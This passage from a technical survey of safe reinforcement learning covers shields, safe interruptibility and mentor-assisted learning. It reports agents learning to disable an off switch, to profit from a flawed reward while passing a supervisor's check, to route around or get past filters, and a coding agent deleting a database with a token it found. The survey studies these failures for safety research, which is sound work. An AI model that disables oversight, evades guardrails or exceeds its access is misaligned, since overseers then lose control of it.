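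Their alternative allows agents slightly less freedom. It keeps a record of the choices agents have made, and allows a risky choice only if the total risk would stay under the limit even for the worst agent the shield permits. In the corridor, this shield allowed about 20% of the greedy agent's choices and kept the risk at the 10% limit. In the power-management task, it allowed 79% of choices at a risk of 1%. However, the shield needs a complete and correct model, and it becomes permissive only after it has built up a large record.

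Many newer shields use an absolute limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that lets a designer block, for example, every action with more than a 5% chance of harm within 15 steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones.

TempestPy mainly saves engineering work. Designers previously had to run a separate command-line program, parse its output table and write their own code to connect it to the training software. TempestPy does this in a few lines. It also includes software that writes the model automatically for a collection of small grid worlds. In one of these worlds, where the agent can slip into lava, unshielded agents learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. Shielded agents with a risk limit of 1% or 0.1% rarely fell in. For any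 other environment, someone still has to write the model, and the tool currently handles only small models.

### Taking the shield away

An overly cautious shield limits what the agent can achieve, so a designer may want to use it only at the start of training. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this on six grid tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. Their shield allows no risk and requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

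The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. Some kept the shield throughout and some never had one. For others, the researchers removed it after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
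|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

Carr and colleagues conclude that agents remain safe after initial training with a shield, but their results support this only when the shield is removed gradually, and even then a few violations remained. When the shield was removed suddenly, agents committed about half as many violations as agents that never had one. An agent that could never take a blocked action hasn't experienced its consequences, so it has to learn them once the shield is gone. In the *CBF-RL* experiments, policies trained with only a filter depended on it in a similar way.

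Gradual removal works because it lets some unsafe actions through while the shield still stops most of them. The agent learns caution from the resulting accidents but has fewer than 1% as many as an unshielded agent. Carr and colleagues recommend removal for overly cautious shields, where entering some of the forbidden states would be unfortunate but not critical. The shield has to stay on if even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

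Shielding also helped the agents learn. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. It therefore found the reward by chance far more often, which gave the learning algorithm more rewards to learn from. In the task with the faster robot, the shield made little difference to the reward, because most of the actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision.

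### Learning the model during training

Every guarantee so far applies only to the model of the environment. If a command's modeled risk is 0.1% but its true risk is 10%, a shield with a 5% limit will allow it. This is the main objection to shielding, and a serious one, because reinforcement learning is most useful in environments that nobody has fully described.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the probabilities during training. The designer specifies which transitions are possible. As the agent acts, the system counts how often each transition occurs and estimates a range for its probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from these ranges. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses 30% and blocks the action,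 while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and the two shields come to block the same actions.

The cautious version can prevent its own improvement. At first, it treats almost every action as dangerous because it has no data about them. If it blocks an action for this reason, the agent never tries it, so the shield never gets the data that could show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Without this exception, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes because they stopped exploring once the shield had approved one route.

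The exception is unlikely to apply at any given step, but an episode of the aircraft task lasts 20 steps, so about 64% of episodes contain at least one random action that no shield has checked. Even so, in most environments the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as an ideal shield computed from the true probabilities.

The clearest measure of the trade-off comes from an environment called gravity, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. Later checkpoints are riskier. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the shield calculates and ran each setting 100 times.

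| Shield in the gravity environment | Average reward | Unsafe episodes after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive, 25 steps ahead | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Adaptive, 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Adaptive, 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive, 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| Ideal, 100 steps ahead | 19.86 | 4.5% |

At 100 steps, the adaptive and ideal shields were about equally safe, but the agent with the ideal shield earned more than twice the reward because the adaptive shield had to learn the probabilities. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it took the dangerous road and earned a reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and earned 5.12 with no unsafe episodes,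 and no setting in between gave a compromise.

Caution about the unknown can also make an agent less safe. In the aircraft task, the agent has to keep its distance from a plane that changes altitude at random. The shield's target was a risk of at most 5%, but the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early and collected a lot of data about it, which made it look safer than the unexplored alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although a safer one may have existed.

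The adaptive method therefore addresses only part of the objection. The designer no longer has to know the probabilities, but the method still needs a complete list of possible transitions. If a transition is missing from the list, no probability range covers it, and the shield doesn't account for the danger until the transition occurs.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement too. Its method can learn the map from samples if the designer states the smallest probability of any possible transition. This condition is needed because the smallest probability determines how many samples are enough. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 1%, about 460 tries are enough to be 99% sure of seeing any particular one. If the smallest probability is one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million tries for every action in every state.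 Rare disasters are the most important outcomes to include in the map, and they are the hardest to find by sampling.

Another option is to estimate risk rather than calculate it exactly. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, trained a neural network to predict how a game continues, and estimated risk from many simulated continuations. A separately trained safe policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high. This reduced violations in a small set of Atari games, whose full models are far too large for a model checker. By their formula, it takes about 740 continuations to estimate a risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But the formula assumes that the network predicts the game correctly, so the original objection now applies to the network.

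### Why computer tasks resist such models

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a shield for language-model agents. The experiments used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. An expert describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The system uses 30 recorded runs per task to estimate how often one combination of facts leads to another. It intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

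Without it, the robot behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. Stopping the robot at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour to 2.60% but also cut task completion to 10.42%. Stopping it at 0.5 resulted in 21.35% unsafe behaviour and 41.14% task completion. A text warning at 0.9, which let the robot continue, did better on both measures than stopping at 0.5, with 14.07% unsafe behaviour and 47.74% task completion.

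These numbers come from a small, repetitive environment. The largest model in the speed tests had 32 states, one for each combination of five yes-or-no facts. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per household task, but formal confidence in the estimates would have required between 530 and about 100,000. They also warn that their confidence bounds don't cover errors caused by leaving something important out of the chosen facts.

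A coding agent's environment is much harder to describe. Forty yes-or-no facts about a server give about a trillion combinations, as many as the Pac-Man safety model, and a real server has far more than forty that could matter. The agent can also write any command or script instead of choosing from a fixed list of moves, and the same command may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. The agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so counting outcomes yields little data about any one situation.

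Mapping the possible transitions is probably the biggest obstacle to using a shield. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the database with a token it found while working. A designer modelling the agent's task would have had no obvious reason to include that token, so a shield computed from the model would have had no path from the task to the deletion.

A shield could still protect a narrow part of the job. For example, it could track whether a command deletes data, whether it targets the live server and whether a tested backup exists. These three yes-or-no facts give only eight possible states, which are easy to check. But something has to determine which facts hold for each command the agent writes. For free-form commands, that will usually be a classifier, and if it misclassifies a deletion as harmless, the shield will calculate the risk of the wrong action.

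## What agents learn when a supervisor changes their actions

When a shield or the Atari Blocker replaces an agent's action, what the agent learns from the result depends on its learning algorithm. Some agents learn as though the supervisor did not exist, while others learn to avoid or get around it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important task. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Going outside now earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. The person only wanted to keep the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions also changed which task it learned to do.

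Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, no matter how often people have interrupted it before. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. This is a sensible aim if the reward describes the task correctly, which they assume.

They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent's policy chooses action a in state s. Let σ(a | s) be the same probability for the interruption policy, which might make the robot stop or back away from a cliff. I(s) says how strongly state s calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1, and θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. The agent then executes action a with probability

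θ I(s) σ(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

Researchers still use this mixture. In *Q-OIL* (2026), which deals with learning from human interventions, a person's own actions take the place of σ.

### Two ways to value the next step

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward after the agent executes action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the targets are

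Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent executes next.

Q-learning values the next state, s′, by its best action, even if a supervisor then prevents that action. Sarsa uses the action actually executed. If a supervisor often forces a poor action in s′, Sarsa lowers its estimate for every action that leads to s′.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in an example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move on for a reward of 1. In the second state, it could earn 1 again, but at least half the time an interruption forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, always taking the action with the higher reward is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always staying is worth 1.8. With interruptions, moving on is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa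 therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nothing interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move on.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the executed one. The paper also considers an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and proves that designers could make it safely interruptible. Nobody can build that agent, but the proof shows that a sufficiently intelligent learner need not resist interruption.

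### From the policy to the executed action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this work to any kind of intervention. Their modified-action Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards, plus one new function:

P(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action a in state s, given its policy π.

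Without a supervisor, P(a | π, s) is simply π(a | s). Suppose a guardrail forbids the database agent to drop the database. If it makes the agent choose again among the allowed actions, the function is

P(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z for an allowed action, and 0 for a forbidden one,

where Z is the total probability the policy gave to allowed actions. If the guardrail instead rewrites every "drop" as "repair a copy", the whole probability of dropping goes to that one action. With invented numbers:

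| Action | Policy chooses | Executed after a block | Executed after a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a copy | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Repair in place | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Drop and rebuild | 50% | 0% | 0% |

*MENTOR* (2026) applies a block of this kind to language models. While the model writes a tool call, the system removes unsafe tool names and argument values from the options for the next token (a word or part of a word). It removes part of a tool name only if every name the model could complete from it is unsafe. If "book_train" is forbidden but "book_flight" is allowed, the model can still write "book_".

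The function takes the whole policy as its input, not just the agent's choice in the current state, so a supervisor can simulate the policy and decide from the result whether to let the agent act. The function can also describe a worn-out motor that no longer does what the policy commands.

### Four objectives

Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that an algorithm might pursue in this setting. They lead to the same policy in an ordinary environment, but not when something changes the agent's actions. Three of them use the equation

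Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average value of the next state s′),

where R(s, a) is the reward, and differ only in how they value s′. The fourth, direct reward maximisation, uses no such equation. It tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most:

choose π to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards the agent collects with the supervisor in place.

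| Algorithm | Value of the next state | Interventions it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q(s′, a′) | None |
| Virtual Sarsa (the repaired version) | The average Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π | None |
| Empirical Sarsa (the ordinary version) | The average Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from P | Future ones |
| Direct reward maximisation | Not used | All |

The function P doesn't appear in the first two rows, so their solution is the best policy for an environment without a supervisor, even though the agent trained with one. In Empirical Sarsa, P affects the value of the next state, but the agent still picks its current action as if the supervisor would not change it.

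An agent that takes interventions into account can gain in two ways. It can move to states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Empirical Sarsa and direct reward maximisation both reward this. It can also choose an action that keeps the supervisor from intervening at that moment, which only direct reward maximisation rewards. Langlois and Everitt cite the Atari agent that got past the Blocker as an example of the problems that can arise when an agent responds to its filter.

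Virtual Sarsa ignores interventions even though it is on-policy, which means it learns about the policy it follows. So the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning isn't the deciding factor in why Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently. Earlier researchers had explained the difference that way because Sarsa is on-policy, whereas Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about one policy while following another.

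Another weakness of Empirical Sarsa is that it may never settle on a policy. Suppose the supervisor overrides an action only when the agent is certain to choose it. Until then, the action looks best, so the agent chooses it more often. Once the agent is certain to choose it, the supervisor overrides it and the action looks bad.

### A test with three states

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small environment with a deliberate flaw in its reward. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. The episode ends after the agent completes the task, exploits the flaw, or aborts.

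| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3. Nobody supervises the simulation. The designers want the agent to choose reality and complete the task, which earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average.

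When the supervisor forced Q-learning to abort, the algorithm lowered its estimate for "abort" and left its estimate for "exploit" unchanged. Because the agents took random actions 10% of the time during training, the simulated agent did something other than exploit in about one of every fifteen checks, and the supervisor then let the real action through. If that action was exploit, it earned 3, so Q-learning had evidence that exploiting was the best action in reality. Empirical Sarsa learned the same about exploiting, but it based its estimate of the value of being in reality on what usually happened there, which was a forced abort.

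The values below follow from the rewards if we ignore random exploration. All 100 training runs of each algorithm led to the same choice.

| Algorithm | Estimated value of choosing reality | Estimated value of choosing simulation | Choice | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | 2.8 | 1.2 | Reality | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | −2.6 | 0.6 | Simulation | 0.6 |

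Direct reward maximisation earned the most, with a policy that satisfied the supervisor's check and still profited from the flawed reward.

The other three algorithms began with the intended behaviour because of how they broke ties between equal estimates, then learned behaviour that earned less. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here. These agents openly try to exploit the flaw and the supervisor catches them every time, so the supervisor can see that the reward needs fixing.

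That argument is a good one during training, when somebody can act on what they see. In deployment, an agent that keeps triggering interventions gets no work done. It is also safe only while the supervisor is there, because an agent that ignores interventions will do whatever its reward favours once they stop. The warehouse robot would then carry boxes as intended, but the agent in the three-state test would exploit the flaw.

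### The off switch and the whisky

Two earlier tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) show that ignoring interventions can help or hurt. In both, the agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points.

In the off-switch test, the shortest route passes through a cell where a supervisor stops the agent half the time. A stopped agent stays there until the episode ends and loses a point per step, for a total of −100. The agent can take a longer route and step on a button that disables the off switch. This earns more on average, but the designers want the agent to leave the button alone.

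In the whisky test, a flask worth 5 points stands on the way to the goal. After drinking it, an agent takes random actions most of the time and has trouble reaching the goal. Here the designers want the agent to expect the change in its actions and walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with slightly altered grids:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
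|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa and direct reward maximisation | Yes | No |

Every algorithm passed one test and failed the other. The Virtual Sarsa result for the off switch is less clear because some runs alternated between the two routes, probably due to a fixed learning rate. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions treats a supervisor's override the same way as damage the agent has done to itself.

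### Recording the chosen or the executed action

Q-learning can pass both tests if the designer changes which action it records. If it records the executed action, the override doesn't affect what it learns, as the off-switch test requires. If it records the action the agent chose, it treats the drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the intervention depends on the agent's choice in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor in the three-state test, who judges the agent by its behaviour in other states.

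The choice of which actions an agent learns from is easy to get wrong. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, a neural network version of Q-learning, ignored the off switch as the theory predicts, but only after they changed the program to record the move the agent was forced to make (up) instead of the one it proposed (left). They also had to base each learning target on a single step. When they used three steps, the targets included actions executed after the agent drank the whisky, and Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the flask.

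*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares four ways to record a changed action. Suppose the database agent proposes to drop a table, the guardrail renames the table instead, and the repair succeeds and earns a reward of 1.

| What the algorithm records | Entry | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen action | Drop: 1 | Proposing to drop a table works |
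| The chosen action with a penalty | Drop: 1 minus the penalty | Proposing to drop a table is costly |
| The executed action | Rename: 1 | Renaming works; nothing about dropping |
| Both | Drop: 1 minus the penalty; rename: 1 | Renaming works and proposing to drop is costly |

The first record is accurate only while the guardrail stays on. Without it, the agent will drop tables.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the four records on a simulated drone that had to hover in place, with five algorithm variants and ten runs each. Recording the chosen action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action hurt training when the guardrail substituted a random safe action, but helped when it substituted the safe action closest to the agent's choice. The harm was clearest with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that assumes its training data come from its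 current policy. That policy may almost never choose the action that was randomly substituted. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the executed action only for off-policy algorithms.

Off-policy algorithms can even benefit when a supervisor changes their actions. In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) had a language model correct a learner's movements and stored the corrected actions as training data. They prove that the learner still reaches the best policy if it earns at least as much reward with the corrections as without them. Correcting clumsy movements can meet this condition, but stopping an agent from exploiting a flawed reward can't, because it lowers the reward the agent earns.

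Penalizing an agent for interventions gives it a reason to avoid them, which is the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong wanted. Pronovost and colleagues do this deliberately. They count interventions as negative reward, and show that a robot's policy should approach an expert's if the supervisor intervenes when the robot prefers an action that the expert would not. But an agent can also avoid penalties by hiding its actions or disabling the guardrail, so a penalty is a reasonable choice only where the agent can do neither.

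### Actions that stay blocked

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent block makes this impossible. At least in an algorithm that keeps a table and records executed actions, the estimate for a blocked action stays at its starting value. If that value is high, the agent keeps proposing the action and overrates every state where the action seems available. If it is low, the agent rarely proposes the action.

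Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, the cap θ is 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so it approaches 1 without reaching it. The agent explores at random with probability 1/√n, so it explores without being interrupted with probability 1/n. If it has three actions and one is forbidden, it will take the forbidden one about five times in the first million visits, about half of them in the first thousand. This assumes that the forbidden action never looks best to the agent; if it does, the number is higher. The schedule may be acceptable when the forbidden action only gets a robot wet in the rain, but not when taking it once would be catastrophic.

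*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) proposes blocking actions based on how the agent reached its current state. For example, a robot with a faulty motor might break if it moves right twice in a row. A rule against this still lets the robot try "right" in every cell of a grid, as long as it sometimes arrives from another direction. A stricter rule might allow "right" only after two moves up. In a four-by-four grid, the robot could then never move right from the two lowest rows, and might miss the best route. Chen gives a condition for checking in advance whether a rule preserves the best policy, but it applies only to fully known environments with no randomness. It also doesn't help with a command that is dangerous regardless of how the agent reached the state.

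Another solution is to stop estimating the value of blocked actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning that values the next state by its best permitted action. The agent can then learn the best policy the block allows without trying a blocked action. But its estimates now depend on the block, and a state in which the block no longer applies may look more valuable, which gives the agent a reason to switch the guardrail off if it can.

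### Language models

These proofs concern algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and the tests used tiny environments. Language models are usually trained with policy gradient algorithms instead, which adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to a better result than expected. *StepGuard*, for example, trains its guard model with GRPO, an algorithm of this type. One exception is *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which trains a small language model as a guardrail with a form of Q-learning, in which each possible next token is an action. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the method considers only the more likely ones at each step.

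Orseau and Armstrong left open whether safe interruptibility is easy to achieve in algorithms that search directly for a policy. Ma and colleagues have since found that if the supervisor takes over in state s with probability g(s), the policy-gradient training signal from that state is multiplied by 1 − g(s), so it is zero when an override is certain. The policy can therefore remain unreliable in the states where the supervisor steps in most. A common remedy is to also train the agent to imitate the supervisor's actions at the overridden steps.

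An agent can learn to stay away from its supervisor even if it gets no signal at the overridden step, because its earlier actions still get credit or blame for everything that followed, including the result of the override. In the off-switch test, Leike and colleagues also trained A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, and it learned to press the button. Of the agents they tested, A2C is trained most like a language model, although its network was tiny.

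Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, in a separate task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The supervisor reversed the agent's preferences, so the actions its policy favoured were the least likely to be carried out. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa chose the best action every time, but earned −0.46 on average because of the reversal. REINFORCE, unlike all the other algorithms, split its choices about evenly between the best and middle actions, and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact description of its behaviour to future work.

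A language model may also be able to read about the intervention. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, for instance, puts the guardrail's written feedback into the agent's context. The feedback becomes part of the state from which the agent chooses its next action, so the agent can respond to it without further training. Even a Q-learning agent would take such feedback into account, because Q-learning is indifferent only to changes to the agent's actions, not to changes in what it observes.

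It is therefore safer to assume that a language model trained under a guardrail will adapt to it. Developers can test for this by switching the guardrail off in a sandbox and counting how often the agent tries forbidden actions. They can also leave it on and check whether the agent has begun to favour tools or routes that the guardrail doesn't cover.

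## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require an agent to keep trying every action in every state, which no agent can do if one of the actions is fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that any agent guaranteed to become optimal in every possible environment must also keep trying everything, so it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee and asking a person what to do instead of finding out for itself.

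### What a guarantee of optimality costs

A "possible environment" here is any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value it could still achieve shrinks to zero with probability 1.

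The word "still" makes this standard easy to meet. If an agent has wrecked its own hardware and can never earn another reward, it meets the standard, because no policy could do better from that point.

The proof also assumes that the agent's value in its actual environment never approaches 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. The agent may receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but it can't receive near-perfect rewards forever.

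Suppose an agent restarts a server with some untested setting nine times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical except that a tenth restart brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it never sees a difference and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second one, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, which breaks the guarantee. The agent therefore has to try a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh, and so on without end.

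If a course of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that limit is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can survive indefinitely only if, after some point, no recognisable situation gives it even a small chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world could nearly always find a way to destroy itself.

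The theorem holds for any event. For example, the agent either deletes a particular database at some point or permanently runs out of opportunities to delete it. Running out of opportunities is a good outcome in this case, and a guardrail that never failed would bring it about. But the theorem also applies to the event that the agent disables the guardrail.

All this is a reason not to demand the guarantee. It doesn't show what will happen to practical agents, which lack the guarantee, or when the destruction will occur. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs every computable environment, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. They illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. The first always earns a reward of 0.5. The second earns nothing until some unknown moment, which may never come, and earns 1 after that. Trying the second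 action is worthwhile at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever earn 1 is down to about 1%, and further attempts would lose more reward than they could be expected to gain. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring at that point.

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about the paper, Cohen gives blunter advice: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen says a person or some other trusted entity should explore for the agent.

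The paper's own agent, Mentee, works this way. It estimates how much it would learn by letting a mentor act for a while, and hands over control more often when that estimate is high. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control approaches zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. They tested an approximate version in a ten-by-ten grid with traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 6.7% of steps and scored higher than its mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

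Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its other behaviour has no safety guarantee. When it acts alone, it follows its own beliefs about the environment and can still fall into a trap if they are wrong.

### Why the chances of safety have to be multiplied

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) aim to limit the risk from everything the agent does, including the actions it takes alone. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts alone or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that.

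The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the agent's aim is to maximise this product. Small risks compound quickly:

| Chance of safety per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
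| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Learning theory usually adds up an agent's payoffs over time. It measures the agent by its regret, the difference between what some reference policy would have achieved and what the agent achieved. An agent counts as successful if its average regret per step approaches zero. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step looks almost perfect by this measure, because it falls short of complete safety by only 0.001 per step. But it has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 steps.

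Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as

(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs),

where both products use the inputs the agent actually met. If the mentor would have avoided catastrophe with probability 99% and the agent does so with probability 95%, the regret is 0.04. They require this total to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. That sounds impossible, because risk accumulates over a run. But the agent knows T in advance and can be more cautious in a longer run.

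The agent never observes its payoffs, because the world only reveals whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers and needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: using the mentor's answer for a similar input is almost as safe as using the right answer. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a, then

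|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. If a mentor has shown how to move a table of 100 rows safely, the same steps should be nearly as safe for a table of 101.

### When the agent can stop asking

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, while the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

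The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help identify it in the others. There are many wrong choices, but local generalization keeps the risk of each one small because both actions must be equally safe at the borders between sections.

With L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 times never asks in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. An agent that asked 10,000 times could learn the right action in every section. But if its rate of asking keeps falling, then in a long enough run the number of sections can be far larger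 than the number of questions and still far smaller than the number of steps.

The positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, meaning one that an ordinary learner could learn if catastrophes were impossible. Regret and the rate of asking then both approach zero. One version of the condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension d. A learner that hears the right answer after every guess can then limit its mistakes to d, even if an opponent picks the inputs.

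Some very simple rules fail this test. Suppose the mentor deletes log files older than a cut-off the agent doesn't know. An opponent who can set each file's age with unlimited precision can keep choosing ages that force the agent to guess, so the mistakes never end. The theorem still covers this rule if the ages are spread out enough that no narrow range comes up too often. The formal condition is then that the class of policies has a finite VC dimension, a different measure of complexity.

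The algorithm for two actions works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them all equal weight.
2. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor regardless of the input and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. On the other steps, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up the action that candidate would take.
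4. It then searches its stored answers for the most similar input on which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is close enough, the agent acts alone. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

The candidate list limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. With L = 1 and a maximum distance of 0.0001, for example, a mistake adds at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, so 100 mistakes add at most one percentage point. The similarity check wouldn't be enough without the list, because if the agent made a tiny mistake at every step, the risk would still compound as in the table above.

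### Environments that the agent can ruin

The 2024 model covers only whether the agent avoids catastrophe, and it compares the agent and mentor on the same inputs. But an agent's actions usually affect what it faces next, and its user wants it to achieve something as well as stay safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where some moves can't be undone and nobody resets the agent.

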